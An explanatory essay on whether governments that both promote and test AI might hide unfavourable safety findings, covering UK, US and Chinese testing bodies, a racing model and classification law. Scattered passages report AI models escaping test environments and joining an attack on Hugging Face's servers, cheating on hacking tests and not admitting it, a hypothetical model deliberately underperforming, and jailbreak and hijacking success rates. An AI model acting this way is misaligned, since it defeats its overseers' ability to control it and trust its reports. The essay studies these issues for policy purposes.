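On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Within a week of the announcement the European Union banned exports of British beef.

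Phillips concluded that the government hadn't lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing what they saw as an alarmist overreaction. He also found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The campaign of reassurance was still a mistake, and the public felt betrayed when it collapsed. An investigator looking only for suppressed drafts would have missed most of this, because the officials had disregarded the caveat in their own thinking too.

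The loss of trust led to the Food Standards Agency, which the government had designed before Phillips reported. The nutrition scientist Philip James drew up the proposal in 1997. In his summary, reproduced in the University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency*, he wrote that decisions on food were secretive and that people thought political and industrial interests determined them. More than 630 organisations and individuals responded to the proposal. The new agriculture minister, Jack Cunningham, reported to Parliament that there was widespread support for clearly separating the regulation of food safety from the promotion of the food industry (Hansard, 1997).

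The University of Reading's *The Food Standards Agency* summarises Cunningham's plan for a body independent of producers and free to publish its findings. The explanatory notes to the *Food Standards Act 1999* describe the power to publish advice to ministers as important to the agency's independence. The agency opened in April 2000. In *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency*, John Krebs credits it with raising public trust, but he was its first chairman and so not a neutral judge.

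### Britain's AI plan and its ties to developers

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who advised the Prime Minister on AI, wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Its 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reports that the plan led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund this year. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When an MP asked whether these contained measurable deliverables, the minister replied that they existed "to support industry cooperation", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

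One UK minister is involved in both promoting and testing AI. In July, Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office, which now houses the UK institute, and the business department, whose job includes attracting investment.

Clifford's own jobs raised the sharpest questions. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. His post as an adviser was unpaid and filled by direct appointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), which records an MP's question about his financial interests. Anthropic then hired him, and he planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

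The science minister, McDonald (2026), later said that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company and didn't use inside information to its advantage. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

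Clifford resigned on 6 September. The next day another committee chair, Liam Byrne, sent ministers six questions in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), including whether they would publish the assessments behind their original decision and how far officials had considered public perception of it. McDonald kept Clifford in post until 6 November under tighter terms, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required fortnightly reports to the department.

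ARIA funds research and doesn't run the government's tests of frontier models, so the affair isn't evidence that anyone altered a safety finding. It does show that officials thought they could manage a conflict of interest that two committee chairs found alarming. MPs have asked similar questions about the Sovereign AI Fund. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records a question about the venture-capital background and personal connections of the fund's new head, and the reply that the appointment followed a three-month competition.

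The UK institute's record gives some evidence that it has not softened its findings. It published its report on the Mythos 5 incident in August, well after the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal to submit its latest model became public in September, and the institute published another misalignment finding about Mythos 5 in October. The timing doesn't prove anything about why Anthropic refused, but anyone drafting the institute's next report will know that the refusal became public soon after the August report.

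Ministers describe the relationship more favourably. On 3 December the Foreign Office told an MP that the institute has "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before deployment. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), left out the September refusal. It may be accurate about other models, and it concerns access rather than a test result, but it would leave a reader thinking that the voluntary system had no gaps.

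### American stakes and contracts

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for faster construction of data centres, fewer regulatory barriers and more exports of American AI. It also gave the US testing centre a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. The Commerce Department is responsible for both the exports and the centre. The centre's focus areas in 2026 include the adoption of American AI, so a single small office now both promotes and tests AI, the same combination that caused problems for the AEC.

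The Commerce Department became an investor in August 2025, when the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10% of the company. Most of the money came from grants the government had already promised. Intel doesn't develop frontier models, but it sells to the same market. In December 2025 President Trump said that the government would also take 25% of Nvidia's sales of one advanced chip to China, which would give the Treasury a direct interest in demand for AI hardware.

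The US government is also a large customer of AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Buying from a developer doesn't guarantee good relations with it, as the government's later penalties against Anthropic show, and an administration that has fallen out with a developer may welcome bad news about it.

These ties give governments a motive to protect the industry as a whole, but they don't show that anyone changed a test result to do so. The closest case is the reported 2026 order to stop publishing on models' capabilities, which concerned actual findings, but the reported reason was national security.

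Under an earlier administration, the Commerce Department did publish bad news about a domestic company. In November 2024, three months after the department signed a voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic, its testers reported that publicly known methods got past the safeguards of the company's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). The next published evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, appeared 13 days after the full model went on sale. That was too late to help the first buyers, but a delay of that length can be explained without political motives.

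### France, Mistral and the European AI Act

France backed its national champion, Mistral, while the European Union was still writing its AI law. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, develops large AI models, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in it. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an early adviser and shareholder, and lobbied for lighter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding requirements backed by penalties.

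They only partly succeeded. The final Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those building the most powerful models. A few weeks after negotiators settled the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It argued that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Commission also promotes European AI, and had announced a plan earlier that year to mobilise €200 billion of investment, so it had an industrial reason for delay as well as a practical one. The proposal left in place the Commission's powers over the most capable general-purpose models.

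In both episodes, governments openly pressed for weaker or later rules. This did not require changing any test results, and the French campaign took place before the EU AI Office existed. But weaker rules can lead to fewer findings, because a developer with no legal duty to assess a risk may never produce evidence about it.

### Why a promoter might still want the truth

A government that backs an industry also needs people to trust the industry's products, and it would lose heavily from a disaster. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made this argument when he renamed the UK institute in 2025, saying that none of the growth plan was possible without reducing AI's risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan (2026) has since called public safety and security the government's "overriding priority". The Brookings commentary adds that untrustworthy models scare customers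 away. It notes that the agency housing the US testing centre has ranked the accuracy of facial-recognition systems since 2017, which helps buyers choose between them.

The AEC's officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the young nuclear industry, and Walker credits them with taking safety seriously. After the alarming cooling tests in 1971, they quickly imposed interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. They hid the result while they worked on the problem. Fear of a disaster gave them a strong reason to fix the danger, but not to tell anyone about it.

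The AEC could at least compel reactor owners to make changes, but the American centre and the British institute have no such power over developers. If a finding stays private, the problem may be fixed only if the developer agrees. Publishing the finding lets customers, legislators and other researchers apply pressure that the testers can't.

Timing also weakens a promoter's interest in the truth. Walker observes that the AEC considered growth more immediate than safety, though not more important. A minister can announce a new data centre this month, while the harm from a hidden flaw may come years later or never. The argument from trust works best for faults that customers soon discover, such as a facial-recognition system that keeps misidentifying people. It is weaker for a model that deletes its own logs, because customers could remain satisfied with it for a long time.

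## Rivalry between the United States and China

Officials who only want to promote an AI industry may accept a finding that delays one company by a few months, but those who think they are racing a hostile state will worry about what the rival does in that time. The full title of the American AI Action Plan begins with "Winning the Race".

Such officials have reasons to treat the same flaw differently depending on which country's model has it. Publishing a flaw in a domestic model may help the rival country's hackers and the companies that sell its models, while publishing a flaw in the rival's model does little harm at home and helps domestic companies sell their own.

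A race can also lead officials to stress how strong the rival is. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, opened with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the US led by about three months, rather than the 18 months that some in the industry claimed. Five months later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Officials can cite a narrow lead to justify spending and restrictions, or a wide one to encourage customers to buy American.

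### Why knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race between n development teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions, but skill matters more relative to risk-taking as µ increases.

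A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

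Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, can't see a close competitor to fear. They all choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so the weak teams take the risks. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Hostile teams, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | Less hostile teams, risk-taking matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
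|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance, the first row, is safest in both columns, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. But a government that tests its own models is no longer ignorant, so it can only choose between keeping its results private and sharing them. Sharing is more dangerous than secrecy in the hostile race but safer in the less hostile one.

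This gives a racing government a respectable argument for keeping quiet about how capable its AI systems are, but not for hiding how they misbehave. Every team in the model knows exactly how much danger each level of safety brings, so none can learn that an AI system is less controllable than they thought. The model also has no governments, testers or voters, and nobody can bluff. The teams all feel the same enmity and choose only once. Safety only slows a team down in the model, although a reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety for a system to work in the real world. The idea of adding a regulator came up in the same discussion.

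### What the US testing centre published about Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed the US testing centre, then called CAISI, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The first came out on 30 September 2025. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes, testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and reported several large gaps:

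- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.
- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
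- R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safeguards. The American figure was 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a warning about the three DeepSeek models tested, but the testers tried no other foreign company's products.

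The choice of ratios also made some gaps sound larger. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) gave the rates behind the last finding as 5% to 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between 94% and 8%. Crypto News Navigator, a minor outlet, complained in *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* that the comparison left out newer, cheaper DeepSeek versions and the option of running the models on one's own computers. Running a model locally keeps data away from DeepSeek's servers, but it doesn't make the model harder to hijack.

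The next report on DeepSeek was more restrained. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

That estimate depends a good deal on the choice of tests. In science and mathematics, V4 Pro scored within about six percentage points of GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on three other benchmarks:

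| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private, or freely rerun this version of ARC-AGI-2. The testers estimated the 32% from a subset of the challenges. They also gave five subject areas equal weight, so the abstract puzzles counted for as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined.

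CAISI had answers to most of this. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they have never seen, which is a good reason to keep a test private. The testers chose their benchmarks before they had results, and they reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. An office looking only for bad news about China could have left out the cost comparison, but CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's finding.

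CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covered a model from another Chinese developer, was partly favorable. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its hacking ability matched that of an American model released four months earlier, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. The testers even used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which the model's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

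The comparison of safeguards was less even. The testers ran the American models with their developers' protective filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might behave differently. The results could therefore mislead a hospital buying access to that service, although the test is a fair one of what a criminal can download.

Later that month, the American and British testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers acknowledged that they had estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41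 tasks.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the study gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on that benchmark and gave only an average, 76.2%, for the American models, which it didn't name. Two weeks earlier, the GLM-5.2 report had given separate scores for GPT-5.5 and for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With only an average, readers can tell that China is behind but not which American model is the most dangerous. There may be a security reason for withholding the separate scores, but a government in an AI race would also prefer to publish only the average.

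### Whether the American imbalance is real

The centre published at least five evaluations devoted to Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, counting a December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Two came out after the reported June order to stop publishing. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 includes no comparable report on an American model after 2024.

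As late as December 2024, the centre published detailed results on a new American model. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compared o1's scores in hacking, biology and software development with those of four other American models. o1 solved 45% of the American testers' hacking challenges, and the best of the other models solved 35%. The report covered only capabilities, not whether o1's safeguards held.

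Two notices from September 2025 allow a closer comparison, because both concern security flaws in AI agents. On 25 September, five days before the DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre had helped find security problems in the two companies' systems. It gave no details and referred readers to the companies' blog posts. OpenAI described tests of its ChatGPT Agent in July, and the news site CyberScoop reported that the work had uncovered two new vulnerabilities. For DeepSeek, the government published the failure rates itself, with a statement from a cabinet minister.

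Some of that difference reflects ordinary security practice. OpenAI can repair a product that runs on its own servers, so testers report a problem to the company first and let it describe the problem publicly once it has a fix. Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model, so a public warning may be the only way to reach its users. The centre also needs no permission to download an open-weight model, whereas it tests unreleased American models under agreements that may limit what it publishes.

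These explanations are incomplete. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, but it appears in the centre's reports only as a comparison for Chinese models. The centre also assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. Agreements with developers needn't rule out embarrassing results. The UK institute tests the same companies' models with their consent, and according to CyberScoop, it reported in July 2026 that five OpenAI and Anthropic models had all tried to cheat in hacking tests and did not reliably admit it when asked.

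The imbalance is real, and the simplest explanation is that the centre followed instructions. The White House ordered it in writing to publish on Chinese models and gave no matching order for American ones. NIST says the centre's mission includes evaluating adversaries' systems for "malign foreign influence" and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This is an open policy of selective attention, but it doesn't show that anyone suppressed a particular American result.

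Rivalry with China does not explain everything the centre has published or left out. In a December 2025 post on cheating, CAISI named OpenAI and Anthropic models that had passed tests by improper means, such as looking up the answers online. More surprisingly, it seems to have stopped publishing one kind of bad news about China, when rivalry would have predicted more of it. The Kimi K2 Thinking report scored how often the model agreed with party talking points, but the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no such scores. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August why these results had disappeared (Khanna, 2026).

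Members of Congress from both parties want the centre to keep publishing about Chinese models. In June the Republican senator Budd (2026) praised it for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" and asked the White House to let it publish its research where possible. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The report's first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative.

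### What China tests and publishes

China's best-documented government-linked testing is done by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, by the political scientist Jeff Ding in the newsletter ChinAI, describes a programme that began in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance. Companies register their models, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results.

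CAICT does publish unfavorable findings about Chinese models. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". A later CAICT report described a Chinese model whose harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. But the report didn't name the model, and ChinAI notes that most of the results are anonymous. Such results can show legislators that Chinese models have serious problems, but they are of little use to a company choosing a model. Anonymity also protects developers that the state wants to succeed, although CAICT may have to offer it to get them to register.

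State-backed bodies in China have publicly addressed the risk of people losing control of AI. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework whose list of future risks includes systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for deception, self-replication and other dangerous behaviour, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". A reassuring result like this deserves the same scrutiny as an American one, including questions about who chose the tests and where they set the red lines.

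Censorship affects what Chinese testers count as a risk. Under rules from 2023, public AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official tests can put politically forbidden answers in the same category as dangerous ones. When CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, they found "sensitive" material in 6% of its written reasoning and called this a new type of content security risk. Without a breakdown of that material by category, outsiders can't tell whether it concerned weapons or the Communist Party's history.

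American testers treat agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points as a fault. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of these talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese developer that lowered the Chinese-language figure to satisfy American testers could get into trouble at home.

The Chinese state also promotes its models. On 20 July 2026, three days before the American and British assessment of Kimi K3, the state newspaper China Daily reported the model's successes in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026).

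Outsiders can't see which models Chinese companies chose not to register, whether officials removed a finding before publication, or what developers report privately. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that China doesn't require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. No opposition party or independent press can demand those reports from officials, and China has no equivalent of the letters from Khanna and Budd. The absence of a known Chinese cover-up is therefore weak evidence that there has been none.

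In one respect, though, Chinese models are easier to check than American ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro and test them, as the US centre did, without asking the Chinese government or the developer. Such tests don't reveal how developers trained a model or what they keep in-house, but a Chinese official can't easily hide a flaw that foreign researchers can find.

### Whether a shared danger gives rivals a reason to disclose

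Some flaws are specific to one company's product, but others may come from the way everyone builds advanced AI, in which case neither country gains much by winning the AI race. If American testers found that sufficiently capable models tend to deceive their developers, they would want Chinese developers to know, because an out-of-control Chinese system could harm Americans too.

The racing model can be made to support this argument. Enmity (e) measures how bad people consider a rival's success compared with a disaster, so e falls when evidence suggests that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. In the hostile race from the table, with everyone's capabilities known, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on aims. They add that secrecy about capabilities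 can hinder that trust.

There is some evidence that the danger is shared. CAISI found that all 14 Chinese and American models it examined on one set of hacking challenges had at some point tried to guess the answer instead of solving the task. That misbehaviour was mild, but a more serious case came in August 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment and reached the open internet, as American models had done that summer.

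Khanna presented the Kimi K3 escape as a danger of Chinese AI. The letter to Lutnick asked how the government would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models, but did not mention the incidents involving American models. A reader in Beijing could just as easily take those as proof that American companies are reckless. If each country publicises only the other's incidents, neither shows its rival that they share the problem.

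A rival government may also distrust an admission of AI risk. Chinese officials who read an American report on deceptive models might suspect a trick to slow them down, or decide that their own engineers can solve the problem. Reproducible tests would help address the suspicion of a trick, because Chinese researchers could run them on Chinese models. The international network of government testing bodies offers less opportunity for this. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States but not China.

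The two countries can still reach agreements about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions the risk of losing control of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither agreement required a government to reveal flaws in its own companies' models or to let the other verify its compliance.

Evidence of AI risk has changed domestic policy in the United States despite its race with China. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the May 2026 testing agreements a sharp change from an approach that put beating China ahead of guardrails. But officials may still want to keep such evidence from China. The agreements also allow the centre to test models in classified settings, so it can report even alarming results about American systems to the White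 House without disclosing them to Beijing or the American public.

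## Classification and other official secrecy

Classification legally marks information as secret because its release would harm national security. Once an official has classified a test report, nobody who holds it may show it to the public, even if they think the public needs it. Classification is the most powerful way to withhold a finding, so a presidential order limits who may classify information and why. Officials also withhold many unclassified documents under looser rules.

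### How American classification works

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most American government secrets. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the system, and its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still cited the order in August as the source of the rules. No later president appears to have amended the parts described here. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapon design and makes such information secret as soon as someone creates it.

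In the United States, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, and officials authorized by written delegation or presidential designation can classify new information. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also conclude that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as "Confidential" if its release could be expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave.

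A test of a frontier model could easily fit several of the categories, which include technology related to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction. A developer's own study of its model doesn't normally meet the ownership condition, because it isn't government information, so officials can't classify it just because it alarms them. They can, however, classify the US testing centre's report on the same model.

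The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. They must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They must also set an end date for the classification, usually within 10 years and, with a few exceptions, within 25. Even 10 years is very long for AI, because a finding about a 2026 model would be mainly of historical interest by 2036.

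The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment is hard to enforce because an official with mixed motives can record only the security reason. Under the order, officials must also resolve doubt in favour of openness, but this rule gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

A result can also become secret without anyone deciding that its release would do harm. People who summarise classified material, or who follow an agency's written classification guide, must apply the existing markings to what they write, even if they have no authority to classify new information. A June 2026 presidential order called for a classified process for benchmarking advanced AI models. If the guide for that process covers scores as well as methods, an analyst who writes up a new model's score must mark it classified, even if the score alone wouldn't help an attacker.

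The Obama administration's order includes some protections against overclassification. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, put small amounts of secret material in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. Anyone with authorised access may challenge a marking, and agencies must protect them from retribution. But the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August, according to ISOO, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that administrations of both parties have exploited these failures. Ordinary caution probably explains a lot of overclassification too, since an official who releases something harmful risks much more than one who marks a harmless page secret.

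### Secrecy without classification

An unclassified document isn't automatically public. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but it has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
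- Exemption 5 covers certain internal government communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision.

An agency that relies on an exemption must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected material. According to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a requester can ask for an index that describes each withheld document and gives the grounds for withholding it. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case. Judges can check the agency's claims and read the documents in private, but they usually defer to officials on national security.

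Confidentiality agreements with developers are contracts and require no threat to national security. Officials are forbidden to classify a test result to save a company from embarrassment, but that is an ordinary reason for the company to want a broad confidentiality clause. A government that wants to keep the result quiet may therefore find the clause more useful than classification, and it can truthfully say that it is keeping a promise. When officials cite "security" for their silence, it helps to check whether and when anyone classified the result.

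### Which AI findings need secrecy

The order's harm standard is a sensible way to sort AI findings, whatever legal form the secrecy takes. One can ask what a reader could do with the information, how long it would stay dangerous, and whether anyone needs it for protection.

| Finding | Harm from releasing everything | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Anyone can copy it until the developer blocks it | That the safeguards failed and how long this took |
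| Detailed help with a biological weapon | The details stay dangerous for years | Roughly how much the model helped novices |
| A high score in hacking tests | Criminals and rivals learn which model to use | The score, usually, without the attack steps |
| A model that hides its actions from testers | Usually little, unless the report gives away the test | Almost everything except the test's exact design |

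The case for keeping working attack methods secret is strong but often temporary. Once the developer has blocked a prompt, or a software company has fixed the flaw that a model found, the testers can usually publish the details. A prompt that works on an open-weight model may stay dangerous for as long as people use their downloaded copies. Biological details stay dangerous even longer, because a method for making a virus spread more easily would work just as well in ten years.

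Britain's AI Security Institute already sorts its work in roughly this way. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* withholds all details of its work on dual-use science, which can both help and harm people. But it describes 50 tasks that measure whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet. In one task, a model has to steal an AI model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing.

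The case for secrecy is usually weaker when the evidence shows that a model deceives its testers, because publishing it helps the model's users much more than it helps attackers. But publishing the exact test might help later models recognise it, because models learn from text on the internet. A report might also reveal a phrase that reliably triggers the bad behaviour, or show an enemy when a military system will fail.

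Private organisations have published a good deal about misbehaviour by AI models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could leave out whatever it considered too dangerous, so these publications don't prove that every detail of the incident was safe to release. Still, a government would need a specific reason to publish less about a model that only lied in a simulation.

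Officials sometimes treat a secret report as something they can only release or withhold whole. Suppose that a classified report finds that a model, here called Model X, helps people with a dangerous biological procedure, and that it hid this ability in an earlier test. A public summary could read:

> In March the centre tested Model X with its safeguards on and off. Sixty volunteers without laboratory training attempted a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. With the safeguards off, those who used the model succeeded substantially more often than those who used only the internet. The safeguards blocked most of this help, but not all. In an earlier test the model had scored below its real ability, and its written reasoning suggests that it did so deliberately. The centre has moderate confidence in that explanation. The developer has since changed the safeguards,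 and the centre has not yet retested them. The centre has withheld the task, the prompts and the exact success rates because they could help someone cause harm. It will review that decision in a year.

A hospital could use this summary to choose a model, and a legislator could ask why nobody had retested the safeguards, without either learning which biological step the volunteers attempted. An official might object that the summary still tells a would-be attacker which model to try. That risk could justify delaying the summary until the developer had fixed the safeguards, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the sentence about the model hiding its ability.

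### Plutonium, a bomber and a reactor

Officials have long used secrecy to protect themselves as well as their countries, though the older cases vary in how clearly they show it.

The clearest example of an agency using classification to protect itself is a memo written on 17 April 1947 by Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American nuclear programme had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. There is little sign that the patients had agreed to this. Haywood's memo asked staff not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents secret. The memo didn't mention an enemy or a weapon, and it exempted documents about treatments that benefited patients, so the AEC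 could still publish favourable results.

Investigators seldom find a motive stated this openly. The memo became widely known only in the 1990s, when a committee appointed by President Clinton examined the government's radiation experiments. The current order would forbid Haywood's instruction, but a more careful official could give the same instruction by citing national security and not mentioning lawsuits.

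The second case began in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, and killed nine people. Three of them were civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even for the trial judge to read in private. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government, also without reading the report. The decision established the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security.

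One of the engineers' daughters found the report on the internet in 2000, after the Air Force had declassified it. The report contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it recorded that an engine had caught fire and that the Air Force had not made modifications it had ordered to reduce that risk.

The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case in 2003, and a federal appeals court rejected the fraud claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The appeals judges reasoned that the Air Force had never clearly sworn that the report described the secret equipment. They said its statements could also mean that the report would reveal how a B-29 worked, which might have been sensitive at the time. The case shows how a document that embarrassed the Air Force could stay secret for decades based on a claim that no judge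 had checked against the text, though it doesn't prove that officials lied.

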